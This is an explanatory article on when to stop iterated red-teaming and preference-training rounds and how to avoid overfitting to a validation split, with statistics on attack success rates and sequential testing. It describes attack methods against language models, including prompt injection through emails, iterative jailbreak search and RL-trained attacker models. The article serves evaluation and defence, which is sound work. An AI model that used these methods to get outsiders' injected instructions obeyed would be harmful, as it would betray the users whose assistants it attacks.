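# When to stop iterated adversarial search and preference rounds, and how to avoid overfitting to the validation split

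## What a round consists of and what a stopping rule decides

Iterated adversarial search tests and hardens AI systems in repeated rounds. In each round, a team or a program proposes new attacks, or new defences against known attacks, scores them, and keeps whatever scores better than what it already had. Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, use the method to find inputs that make a language model give harmful answers or obey an outsider's commands. Developers use it to repair those failures. A stopping rule is a condition, stated before the first round, that ends the rounds when it is met. It affects both how much work the exercise takes and how the final score should be interpreted, because the meaning of the score depends on why the rounds ended.

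*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the idea of two sides improving against each other to game-playing programs that reached superhuman strength through self-play. Early automated red teaming used one language model to write test cases for another. Later attackers such as PAIR and TAP refined a single prompt over repeated queries to the target. More recent systems, such as Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, train attacker and defender together.

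### The parts of a round

The target is the system under attack, such as a chatbot or an assistant with access to someone's email. The attacker, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, produces inputs meant to make the target misbehave. If there is a defender, it screens the target's inputs, filters its outputs, or changes the target itself. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a language model or a fixed check, such as whether a particular file left the machine.

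The ACEA platform sets any attacker against any defender over a shared target. A round begins when the attacker sends a prompt, which the defender blocks, passes on, or rewrites and passes on. The target answers, the defender may filter the answer, and a language model scores the exchange. If the defender blocks the prompt, the platform still generates and scores the target's answer, without delivering it, to record how strong the blocked attack was. These records mattered in one run of thirty rounds, where a deliberately minimal defence reached a defence rate of 100% without blocking anything, because the target refused all thirty prompts unaided.

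Rounds are comparable only if success means the same thing in each. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed for agents, which are language models that act through tools. To keep rounds comparable, it holds the task and the evaluator fixed and changes only the surroundings that the agent sees.

A candidate is a proposed attack, defence, prompt or model, and the incumbent is the best one kept so far. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write out the keep-if-better step that connects them. A proposer draws K candidates from the incumbent c (four in most of their runs), and the loop scores each candidate c′ on the same n cases as the incumbent. The measured gain is the average difference per case:

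gain(c′) = (1/n) · Σ [r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ)]

Here r is 1 if the system handles case xᵢ correctly and 0 if it does not. The candidate with the largest gain replaces the incumbent if that gain is above zero. Cases that both systems get right or both get wrong do not affect the gain, so if a candidate fixes seven failures and introduces four new ones on 100 cases, its three-point gain depends on only those eleven cases.

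In many campaigns, a candidate must do more than raise the score to be accepted. *JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) hardens web applications rather than language models, but its loop has the same parts. It accepts a new defence only if the defence blocks every attack verified so far, passes all the ordinary tasks set aside for this check, and adds at most 10% to the 95th-percentile response time. A candidate that fails goes back for revision, and the attacker faces only the accepted incumbent. Attackers keep incumbents too. The test attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ranks its attempts by success, then score, then how early it found them.

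### A preference round

A preference round changes a model's weights instead of its prompt or filters. Each training pair holds a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected output, and training makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. For example, if a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, the preferred output is a refusal and the rejected output is a set of working instructions. In a pair for training an attacker with the same goal, the preferred output is a prompt that got the chatbot to give the instructions, and the rejected output is a prompt that did not.

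In a typical round, the current model writes several outputs for each prompt, a judge ranks them, and the team trains on the resulting pairs. The team then scores the new model and decides whether to keep it. The next round's pairs come from the model this round produced, so a mistake can grow from round to round. If the judge mistakes a polite but harmful answer for a refusal, training makes such answers more common, and the same judge then counts them as progress.

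### The three splits and a running example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A team hardens an email assistant against injected instructions, which are commands that an outsider hides in a message, hoping the assistant will obey them as if they came from its owner. The team has 400 attack scenarios. Each consists of a task from the owner, an email with an injected instruction, and a check for whether the assistant obeyed that instruction. The scenarios fall into 40 families of ten, and each family uses one trick, such as a fake notice from the IT department. The team also has 200 benign tasks, which are ordinary requests with no attack. It tries four candidate defences a round for at most twelve rounds, so it compares at most 48 candidates.

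| Split | Invented example | Who may use it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 200 scenarios, 20 families | The attacker, the people who write defences, any training run | Throughout, without limit |
| Validation | 100 scenarios, 10 families | The scoring program; the team acts on the scores alone | In every round, to compare candidates and decide whether to continue |
| Test | 100 scenarios, 10 families | Nobody during the rounds; afterwards the scoring program | After the rounds have ended, on the final incumbent |
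| Benign gate | 100 tasks | The scoring program | In every round, before the team accepts a candidate |
| Benign test | 100 tasks | Nobody during the rounds; afterwards the scoring program | After the rounds have ended, on the final incumbent |

The team assigns whole families of scenarios, rather than single scenarios, to each side of the split. If two versions of the fake IT notice were on opposite sides, a filter that had only learned the wording of one would do well on the other, and the test score would be weak evidence of how the filter handles a new trick. Yang and colleagues likewise chose held-out attacks that differ from the training attack in their effect and, where possible, in the family of exploit, and they scored those attacks only after freezing the final defence. Before the first round, the team also enters its splits in a registration, a dated record that nobody can alter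 later.

The loop uses the validation split, which some papers call the development or selection set, to choose which candidates to keep. People easily mistake it for unseen data because nobody trains on it. Some candidates score well on its 100 scenarios partly by luck, and the loop keeps them, so after several rounds the incumbent's validation score exceeds what it would achieve on unused cases. Hu and Tang found this excess, called inflation, to be 13 to 20 points in loops that reused a set of only 16 cases. The test split provides a score that was not used for selection.

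### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test behaviours on which an attack succeeds. A behaviour is one harmful act that the attacker tries to cause. In the invented example, each scenario counts as one behaviour and is tried once unless stated otherwise. If the assistant obeys the injected instruction in 12 of the 100 validation scenarios, its validation ASR is 12%.

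The name is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the rate usually counts goals reached and not attacks that worked. With one try per goal the two coincide. With several they come apart, and the number of tries belongs in the name: ASR@k counts a behaviour as broken if any of k tries succeeds. When each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

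1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method drew 392 responses per prompt and its rival drew one, so the reported success rates of 89% and 31% measured different things. Repetition alone can greatly raise the success rate. When they sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Earlier work, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try.

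Anthropic reports both counts for a coding test in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). An attacker had 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios against the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of its tries and broke 13 of the scenarios (32.5%) at least once. The two figures give very different pictures of how vulnerable the model is. The formula can't derive the second figure from the first, because the successes clustered in some scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 independent tries at 0.56% each would have broken about 67% of them, roughly twice the actual share. A team that wants ASR@k therefore has to log the outcome of every try by scenario.

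The judge's errors matter most where hardening has worked, because real successes are then rare. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report a rate equal to its hit rate times α plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). A judge that catches every real success but also flags 2% of failures as successes will report about 3% when the true rate is 1%. Most of the successes the defender sees and tries to repair in the next round are then false alarms.

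### What a stop has to settle

Whoever decides when to stop the rounds has to judge whether there is more to find, whether the system is still usable, and whether the measured number is still credible. Evidence about one of these is seldom evidence about the others.

When a search stops finding bypasses, it shows only that this attacker, with this budget, found nothing more. In the work of Yang and colleagues, 14 of 16 runs ended without a new bypass, but a human expert later broke 4 of the 16 deployments, including at least two from those 14 runs. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from a real email assistant. None succeeded, but he still warned that the result "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) analyses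 a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, and some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models.

Usability needs its own measurement because the easiest way to defeat an attack is to break the system under attack, and attack success alone would count that as a successful repair. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had software agents repair a vulnerable web application. In its baseline, where the agents cooperated and no adversary tested the repairs, up to 60% of the test cases ended with the attack defeated but the service no longer working.

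How far to trust a score depends on which cases produced it and how those cases were used in making choices. Huang and colleagues also hardened a guardrail, a filter around a chatbot, over four rounds. At the end, it stopped 45% of the newest attacks, which the red team had refined against it, and 99% of those from a fixed public collection. Before the first round, the guardrail already stopped 96% of the public attacks, so that score could rise by at most four percentage points, however much the rounds improved the guardrail.

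How much each of the three questions matters depends on the kind of campaign. For an attacker, one success can be enough. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) is a benchmark in which the attacker keeps a record of its earlier attempts while the defender starts afresh each time. A contest ends at the first scored success or after 15 rounds. This rule is sensible for proving that a weakness exists, but it doesn't measure how many others there are or how useful the target is in everyday work.

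A defender has the opposite problem. Nobody finds new holes in a round that isn't run, so stopping early makes the defence look stronger than it is. It can also leave the defence weaker. When Yang and colleagues cut their attacker from 600 queries to 150, the share of held-out attacks that got through the finished defence rose from 6.2% to 10.9%. A hardening campaign therefore needs a minimum search effort as well as a maximum, and a check on ordinary use.

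Training runs tend to stop when a score settles. *RL-ADA* (2026) trains a dialogue agent by reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, but its stopping rule would work with either. Training lasts at least three matches and at most eight, all against frozen opponents. Within those limits, it ends when the agent has won at least 60% of its encounters in two consecutive matches and its win rate has changed by no more than five points since the previous match. A steady win rate means the agent's performance against those opponents has stopped changing much. A new opponent might still beat it, and in preference training the model may meanwhile have begun to refuse harmless requests.

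Selection on the validation split biases the result in favour of whichever side did the selecting. If the invented team picks the defence with the lowest ASR out of 48, that ASR will tend to be too low, whereas a red team that picked the strongest of 48 attacks on the same scenarios would tend to report one that is too high. In practice, the direction of the bias can be hard to determine. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios later used for scoring, which makes the model look weaker than it would on unfamiliar ones. But the attacker had trained against earlier models, and one tuned on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

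## Fixing the rules before the first round

A stopping rule gives little protection if the team writes it after seeing some scores, because the scores can influence the rule. Suppose the invented team starts without one. In round seven the validation ASR falls to 9%, somebody says that anything under 10% is good enough, and the team stops. If the ASR had stuck at 14%, the same people might just as honestly have settled on 15%. Registering the rules before the first round prevents this, because the scores are still unknown.

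### What a registration must contain

A registration has to be exact enough that an outsider can tell afterwards, without asking the team, whether the team kept to it. "We stop when progress levels off" fails this test, because two readers could disagree about whether progress had levelled off. For the invented example, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | What the invented team writes | What this rules out |
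|---|---|---|
| Splits | A hash of every file of scenarios and tasks, with the families on each side | Moving a difficult family out of the test split |
| Versions | The exact versions of assistant, attacker and judge, and the judge's instructions word for word | Redefining success halfway through |
| Thresholds | The ASR gain and the number of benign tasks that a candidate needs for acceptance | Accepting a favourite that narrowly fails |
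| Order of checks | In each round: benign gate, ASR comparison, budget, then the other conditions for ending | Choosing the more flattering reason for stopping |
| Failed runs | The team repeats a crashed run once with the same settings; a second crash counts as a rejection and stays in the log | Repeating runs until a good one appears |
| Budget | At most twelve rounds, 48 candidates and a fixed sum of money | "Just one more round" |
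| Final analysis | One scoring of the final incumbent and the original assistant on the 100 test scenarios, with a 95% interval for the difference | Picking the comparison that looks best |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so the team can publish the hash, keep the scenarios secret, and let anyone who receives them later check that they haven't changed. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of stopping rules inside language models, sealed 8,517 test questions this way. It also removed them from the pool of worked examples that could appear in the models' prompts, where test material can leak even if nobody trains on it.

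The judge's instructions are on the list because they determine what counts as a success. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses language models to mark other models' answers. It warns that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword once they produce an inconvenient result.

The order of checks matters when two conditions hold at once. If a candidate reaches the target ASR in the same round that the money runs out, the order determines whether the team describes the campaign as a success or as unfinished. The team also needs to decide in advance how to treat failed runs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a template in which researchers define an invalid output, say what they will do with one, and state the rate of invalid outputs above which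 they will discard a model.

Fixing thresholds and data splits in advance can change a study's conclusion. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 rules for cutting a model's reasoning short once its provisional answer stops changing. Before testing, they set three acceptance gates, which required savings in computation without much loss of accuracy. On the training problems, 478 rules passed at least one gate, but none did on the development problems, which they had reserved for selection. If they had reported only the training results, they could have presented any of the 478 as a success.

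### Public records, dated files and enforced limits

Registrations differ in who can check them. In a public preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on an open platform that timestamps the entry. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any divergence (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). Thomas and colleagues preregistered their datasets, eleven configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026.

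They also point out that a researcher can run a whole experiment on a language model, like the result, and only then register the plan. Preregistration works in a medical trial because the patients' results do not exist yet. For language models, they propose running the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after the registration. When they tried this, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model failed to reproduce it on the new one. A red team could likewise score its test split in private before registering. It can rule this out by having someone outside the team hold the test scenarios, or by having them written after the registration.

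A dated file in a version-control system, which records every change to a project, takes less work and can stay private. The physics study locked its full specification in such a file before producing any data. It calls the result "an engineering artifact rather than a promise" because tampering would show in the history. That is a little optimistic, since the owner of a private repository can rewrite its history. The commitment is stronger if an outsider keeps a copy of the file or at least its hash.

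Plans also change for good reasons, and a dated file can show when they did. *HESP* (2026), a study of agents that sort security alerts, froze its protocol text and a hash of the source code, added later changes as errata, and disclosed the small trial runs that came before the freeze. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept its plan and amendments in one append-only document and froze each amendment before the runs it governed. Readers can see that one amendment came after an earlier hypothesis had failed, and can give that amendment less weight.

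Limits built into the software go further, because the program stops when someone breaks them. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built a language-model agent that develops steering policies for spacecraft by running its own experiments. The agent can change only the settings in a marked part of the training script, not the code that scores the result. At each turn it must either propose an experiment or ask to stop.

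A proposal has to contain a hypothesis, the new settings, the expected mechanism, a comparison with the best earlier run, and a numerical failure criterion. For example, the agent might write that the idea has failed if the spacecraft still ends more than five metres from its target. Because the agent writes the number before the run, it can't later describe a disappointing result as roughly what it expected.

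The program ends a campaign as soon as one of seven conditions holds. It checks them in a fixed order: the time limit is reached, the limit on successful runs is reached, the target is met, the iteration limit is reached, three proposals in a row have failed or been invalid, the spending limit is reached, or the last six successful runs show no improvement beyond noise. The agent may ask to stop earlier, but the program accepts only if the agent has met the target or completed at least six experiments covering at least four kinds of change. It rejects any claim of success when the target hasn't been met. A separate log records every invalid proposal and failed run.

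The failure criterion is weaker than these limits. The program requires the agent to write one, but meeting it doesn't trigger any of the seven conditions, and Jain and Linares don't report how often runs met their own criterion. The criterion is mainly a record that a person can check later. People can also edit the program, so a team that relies on enforced limits should include a hash of the code in its registration.

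### Tava's study of an attacker and a defender

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, fixed most of the entries above in a dated, version-controlled design, but departed from it at the point where the rounds ended. Tava tested whether an attacker that learns from its successes also becomes repetitive. This matters for hardening because a defender trained against only one kind of attack learns to stop only that kind.

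The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both openly available models. In each round, the attacker received two reinforcement learning updates, with a reward for every attack that a judge scored as successful. The defender then trained on preference pairs. For a successful attack, the preferred output was a short refusal. For a harmless request, the preferred output was the defender's original answer and the rejected output was a refusal.

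Tava split 520 harmful behaviours from the public AdvBench collection into 286 for training, 26 for development (the validation split) and 208 for testing. A second test set held 172 behaviours from another collection, HarmBench. The software blocked any run in which the counts or hashes did not match.

To measure variety, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each development behaviour. A program turned each attack into a vector and calculated the average distance between the eight. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

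ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance for behaviour b after u attacker updates, and the sums run over all behaviours with enough valid attacks to compare. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that variety.

Tava wrote down three conditions under which a run would count as degenerate and stop at once:

- more than 20% of the training attacks were invalid in each of the last three attempts at an update;
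- ASR@8 on the development behaviours had once reached 50% and then stayed at or below 10% for four checkpoints in a row;
- the program had skipped each of the last six attempts because there was nothing to learn from.

A run stopped this way would count as failing the diversity criterion and would stay in the results without being replaced. None of the three conditions was ever met.

The study checked the diversity criterion every four rounds. A run met it if the whole 95% interval around its ADR lay below 0.75 and five other conditions held. The success rate of first attempts against the original defender had to be at least ten percentage points above the untrained attacker's. The attacks had to cover at least 90% of the behaviours, and at most 5% of them could be invalid. The defender had to have completed at least two updates, and its refusal rate on harmless requests could have risen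 by at most five percentage points. With only 56 harmless prompts, that limit allowed at most two extra refusals.

Three runs with different random seeds gave nine checks. The table shows ADR with its 95% interval.

| Round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | None |
| 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | None |
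| 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | All three |

Tava recorded run 1 as a failure at round 8 because the upper end of its interval was 0.754, which is 0.004 above the limit. If the limit had not been fixed in advance, someone could easily have argued that the result was close enough.

Besides the nine checks, Tava measured ADR after every attacker update. After update 22, in round 11, the intervals of all three runs were below 0.75. Tava then departed from the design by deciding, partly for budget reasons, to end training with the checks at round 12. It never ran further rounds, additional seeds, a planned budget check or the held-out evaluation, so neither test set was scored.

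Tava therefore describes the 95% intervals as only nominal. They are not adjusted for the decision to stop or for the three checks per run, both of which can make a result look more certain than it is. The p values, which give the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, have the same limitation and come from tests added afterwards. One of these tests gives p = 0.004 for the average ADR being below 0.75, but Tava treats this only as a description of the three runs. The final checks add little independent support, since 47% to 74% of their attack texts had already appeared at the preceding checkpoint.

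### Optional stopping

Optional stopping means deciding to end a study after looking at its results, without accounting for that choice in the statistics. In Tava's run 1, for example, ADR was 0.66 after update 16, with its whole interval below 0.75, but it was back at 0.83 after update 18. A team that stopped at update 16 would have reported a clear loss of variety that it would not have found two updates later.

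Scores fluctuate like this in most campaigns. If a team stops when the score looks good and continues when it does not, it will tend to stop on a lucky fluctuation, whatever its motive. Tava's budget may well have been running out, but a reader can't tell whether the decision was due to the budget or to the favourable checkpoints just before it. A cap on rounds or spending, fixed at the start, would have ended the runs at a point that did not depend on the scores.

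Statisticians worked out the size of the effect for clinical trials. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated tests raise the false-positive rate, which is the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests the accumulated data at equal intervals:

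| Number of looks | False-positive rate if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Looking at the data three times more than doubles the chance of a false positive, from 5% to 10.7% in a simulation by Lakens (2014) in *data peeking without p hacking*. Three independent tests would give 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The rate in a trial is lower because each look includes the data from the one before, so the results tend to agree.

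### Planned looks and corrected thresholds

A team can look at its results repeatedly and still make a valid claim if it plans the looks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one than it would for a single look. Trials that do this have a group-sequential design. In Pocock's version, the simplest, every look uses the stricter significance level in the last column of the table.

Pocock applies the method to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference would have been significant at 5% in an ordinary test. With five planned looks, the threshold was 1.58%, which the result did not meet. Pocock calls the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

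Other designs use different thresholds at different looks. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, compares them by z-value, the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single test at 5% requires 1.96. With three looks, Pocock's design requires 2.289 each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming design requires 3.471, then 2.454, then 2.004. Pocock's gives a better chance of stopping early. O'Brien–Fleming suits a team that expects to finish and looks early mainly to catch disasters, because its last threshold is close to the 1.96 of a single test. By Pocock's figures, a trial with three looks needs 28% fewer patients on average than a trial with one if the treatments differ by the amount the planners assumed, though it may need up to 15% more.

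These designs require the team to fix the number of looks in advance. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes that requirement. The team registers a function that says how much of the permitted 5% it may have used up by the time it has collected a share t of the planned data. One such function, which closely follows Pocock's design, appears in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*:

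α*(t) = 0.05 · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The team may spend a total false-positive probability of 2.26% by the time it has a third of the data, 3.82% by two thirds, and the full 5% by the end. If the first look comes late, the team recalculates the thresholds from the same function. But the timing of a look must not depend on the results so far, and the easiest way to ensure this is to keep the scores from the people who schedule the looks. Pocock suggested a similar arrangement for clinical trials, in which a small committee would follow the interim results and keep them from the participating doctors.

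A trial collects data about two treatments that stay the same, whereas each adversarial round produces a new attacker or defence. Pocock's levels rely on the overlap between looks, so they do not carry over exactly. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of planned tests, makes no assumption about overlap. Lakens describes it as valid but conservative. For twelve rounds it gives a level of about 0.42% per test. It covers only tests that the team could have listed beforehand, not candidates designed in response to earlier scores on the same cases. Anytime-valid tests, which allow a team to stop at any moment, don't cover such candidates either unless each round brings fresh cases.

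A rough Bonferroni correction for three checks in Tava's study would widen the final intervals by about a fifth, but their upper ends would still be no higher than about 0.72, so the loss of variety on these 26 behaviours is probably real. The calculation ignores the 24 checkpoints per run that Tava had also seen, and it does not cover other behaviours. The unscored test sets could have provided evidence on those other behaviours.

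Some statisticians reject the need for such corrections. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a method for ending language-model evaluations early, follows the Bayesian view that conclusions depend only on the data and prior beliefs, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. But it warns that its stopping decisions may be unreliable if the model drifts during the evaluation or if earlier answers determine which items come next. A hardening campaign deliberately changes the model, and attackers choose their next attempt based on what worked last time. The Bayesian argument therefore gives little reason to skip corrections during the campaign, though it could apply to the final test, where the model and scenarios are fixed.

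### What a registration cannot do

A registered threshold can still be a poor one. Tava calls 0.75 a convention for losing a quarter of the initial variety, and the result depends on the measure of variety. Longer attacks tend to score as less varied, and attacks in two of the three runs had about doubled in length by the end. Tava later added a measure that compares attacks of similar length. By that measure, variety had still fallen in all three runs at round 12, but the upper ends of the intervals were 0.843, 0.751 and 0.800, so none of the runs would have met the criterion. The registration shows that Tava did not choose the more favourable measure after seeing the results, but it doesn't establish which measure is better.

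*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a set of attacks for testing whether AI systems leak private text, reports a similar weakness. Its rules for passing a defence were fixed before any testing, but they take a multiplier worked out for nine attempts of one kind of attack and apply it to others. The multiplier is therefore a consistent convention, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate holds across all 64 attack modules.

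Outside review before the first round can catch some of these problems. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argue for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers carry it out. At that stage, a reviewer can still question the choice of 0.75 as the threshold.

A registration also cannot make a used split fresh. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file, but the team may have tuned its defences on those scenarios a year earlier. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* kept 5,870 questions from an earlier phase out of every choice because the researchers had already seen results on them. The invented team would need a similar entry listing who had used each family of scenarios before, and for what.

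Red teamers may object that fixing the rules in advance suits measurement better than discovery, and for discovery they are right. Tava notes that one lesson from red teaming more than 100 AI products is that human judgment is essential. A tester who notices that the email assistant trusts calendar invitations more than expected should follow that up, even though the registered plan didn't cover it. One exploit that others can reproduce proves that a weakness exists, however the tester found it. But the validity of a claim that attacks succeed 5% of the time, or that a new defence halves that rate, depends on how the team chose its cases and when it stopped.

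Exploration and confirmation can therefore be separate phases. Jain and Linares place no limit on how optimistically their agent searches, because they credit none of its results until a separate audit has repeated the best ones with new random seeds. In their docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same settings averaged 0.61 with ten new seeds. Another candidate averaged 0.38 and became the reported result. The invented team can likewise try anything on its 200 search scenarios, while the registration governs the validation and test splits. If someone finds a new trick during the final test, the team logs it for the next campaign and leaves the current analysis unchanged.

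The confirmation phase comes last, when money and patience are short, and it was one of the things left undone in Tava's study. So the invented team should reserve money for the final test in its budget entry, where extra rounds can't use it up.

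## Stopping when the search finds nothing new

A team can register any stopping rule, so it still has to choose one. A campaign that ended when the money ran out supports a different conclusion from one that ended after a long search without a success. Most rules are of five kinds, and campaigns often combine several.

| Kind of stop | Possible rule in the invented example | What a reader may conclude | What remains open |
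|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Twelve rounds are over | The search got this far with this much effort | Whether a thirteenth round would have found more |
| Target reached | Validation ASR is 5% or lower | One candidate met the threshold on these cases | Whether it would do so on other cases, and how much further the ASR could fall |
| Exhaustion of improvement | A set number of rounds in a row bring no new bypass | New bypasses are rare for this attacker; how rare depends on the number of rounds | What another attacker would find |
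| Small change | The ASR moves by less than two points from one round to the next | The score has settled, if the measurement is precise enough to tell | Whether it has settled at a good level |
| Catalogue tried | The attacker has used all 30 tricks on its list | How the listed tricks did, in the number of tries each one got | Every trick that is not on the list |

A search can be exhaustive only if it works through a fixed list of attacks. Even then, the number of tries per attack matters, because a language model may comply on the tenth try after refusing nine times. Such lists also grow quickly when attacks have several parts. The ACEA platform's attacker combines a technique, a setting and a form of pressure. Shen and colleagues name five techniques, four settings and four forms of pressure as examples, which make 80 combinations, and their thirty-round battles can't cover half of them.

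### How real loops end

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures on why its runs stopped. In the study, language-model agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and revised them after feedback. This loop has no adversary, but it proposes, scores and keeps candidates in the same way as adversarial search. The agent receives a report on four training cases. Five validation cases, which the agent never sees, determine when the run stops and which version it keeps.

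After each validation run, the software checks its stopping conditions in a fixed order and ends the run at the first one that holds. The main conditions are the cap on iterations, the validation target, three iterations in a row without an accepted edit, a spending limit of $60 and a time limit. Of the runs with a cap of three iterations, 54% ended at the cap and 46% ended on the target. The software checks the cap first, so it counts a run that meets its target in the third iteration as ending at the cap. The 54% therefore includes some runs that met the target.

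In 36% of all three-iteration runs, the agent's first program already met the target, so the run ended before any revision. On two of the five tasks, 92% of the gear-fitting runs and 96% of the cable-routing runs stopped because they met the target, mostly with the first program. The final scores of these runs are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents learn from feedback. They are also weak evidence of how far revision could have raised the score, because a cable-routing run could stop with only 11 successes out of 15.

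The rule about unaccepted edits never ended a run. It was meant to catch a stuck agent, but it counted edits rather than gains, and the agents nearly always edited something. Among the runs capped at six iterations, 34% finished with the original program: 5% stopped before revising it, and the other 29% made revisions, in most cases up to the cap, but kept none of them. A rule for stopping when improvement runs out should therefore count rounds without a new success or a measurable gain, even if the agent made edits in those rounds.

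The reliability of a target also depends on the cases used to measure it. In an early version of the study, runs stopped after two perfect scores in a row on their training cases, and one run that stopped this way succeeded on only 70% of the held-out cases. Chen and colleagues then based the stopping decision on validation cases, because the agents received feedback on the training cases and could fit their edits to them. Five validation cases are still few, since a program that succeeds 80% of the time will pass all five in about one of three attempts.

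In ACEA, a battle ends at the round cap or when a condition chosen by the user is met: a target attack success rate, a target defence rate, a streak of wins, or a given improvement in attack success over the starting level. Users can apply each condition to the whole battle or only to the last few rounds. A short window makes a battle more likely to end by chance, since a defence that stops 80% of attacks will get through five rounds unbeaten about a third of the time.

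The platform's report records which condition ended the battle, a good practice that is easy to copy. But the platform has no rule for stopping when the search finds nothing new. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, a run could stop improving at round 30 and continue to round 100 without any notice in the report. A team that wants such a rule has to count the consecutive rounds without improvement from the log.

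*RL-ADA* stops training once two consecutive win rates are both at least 60% and within five points of each other. Its customer-support agent won 59%, 68%, 56%, 64% and 62% of its encounters, so training stopped after the fifth match.

Each of those figures is uncertain by about eight points. If eight points is the standard deviation, two matches with no real change between them will differ by more than five points about two times in three, and two matches with a real change of ten points will still look stable about one time in four. The rule therefore can't reliably distinguish a settled score from a moving one, and a team using it needs more encounters per match or a wider tolerance. *RL-ADA* calls its thresholds pragmatic and treats match differences below about ten points as only a hint of direction.

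A steady win rate also doesn't mean that the agent is ready for use. On twelve held-out scenarios, the final agent chose the right tool 100% of the time, up from 75% at the start, but it still failed a third of the scenarios, as many as before. The paper proposes a separate, stricter gate for deployment, such as a 90% win rate in cases of fraud or identity checks.

### How weak an empty streak is

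Patience is the number of consecutive empty rounds, meaning rounds with no new success, that a team will accept before it stops. People tend to pick a small number such as three, but three empty rounds are weak evidence that there is nothing left to find. If each round has a 20% chance of producing a new success, three rounds in a row will be empty 51% of the time (0.8³).

More generally, if the chance per round is p, the probability of k empty rounds in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. To bring that probability below 5%, a team needs

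k > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of a new success per round | Probability that three rounds are empty | Empty rounds needed to bring the probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

In practice a patience of three does worse than the table suggests, because a streak of rounds without a new success can start in any round. With a 20% chance of a new success per round and a cap of twelve rounds, the rule ends the campaign after 4.7 rounds on average, with about one new success found. Running all twelve rounds would find 2.4 on average, but a team that stopped early would report that its search was exhausted.

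A patience of 14 would fix this, but it is longer than the invented team's whole campaign. Counting attempts instead of rounds gives the team more to work with, since one round can contain many attempts. If n independent attempts have all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is called the zero-failure bound because the system under test never failed. For 300 attempts, it is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of series of 300 attempts would contain no failures.

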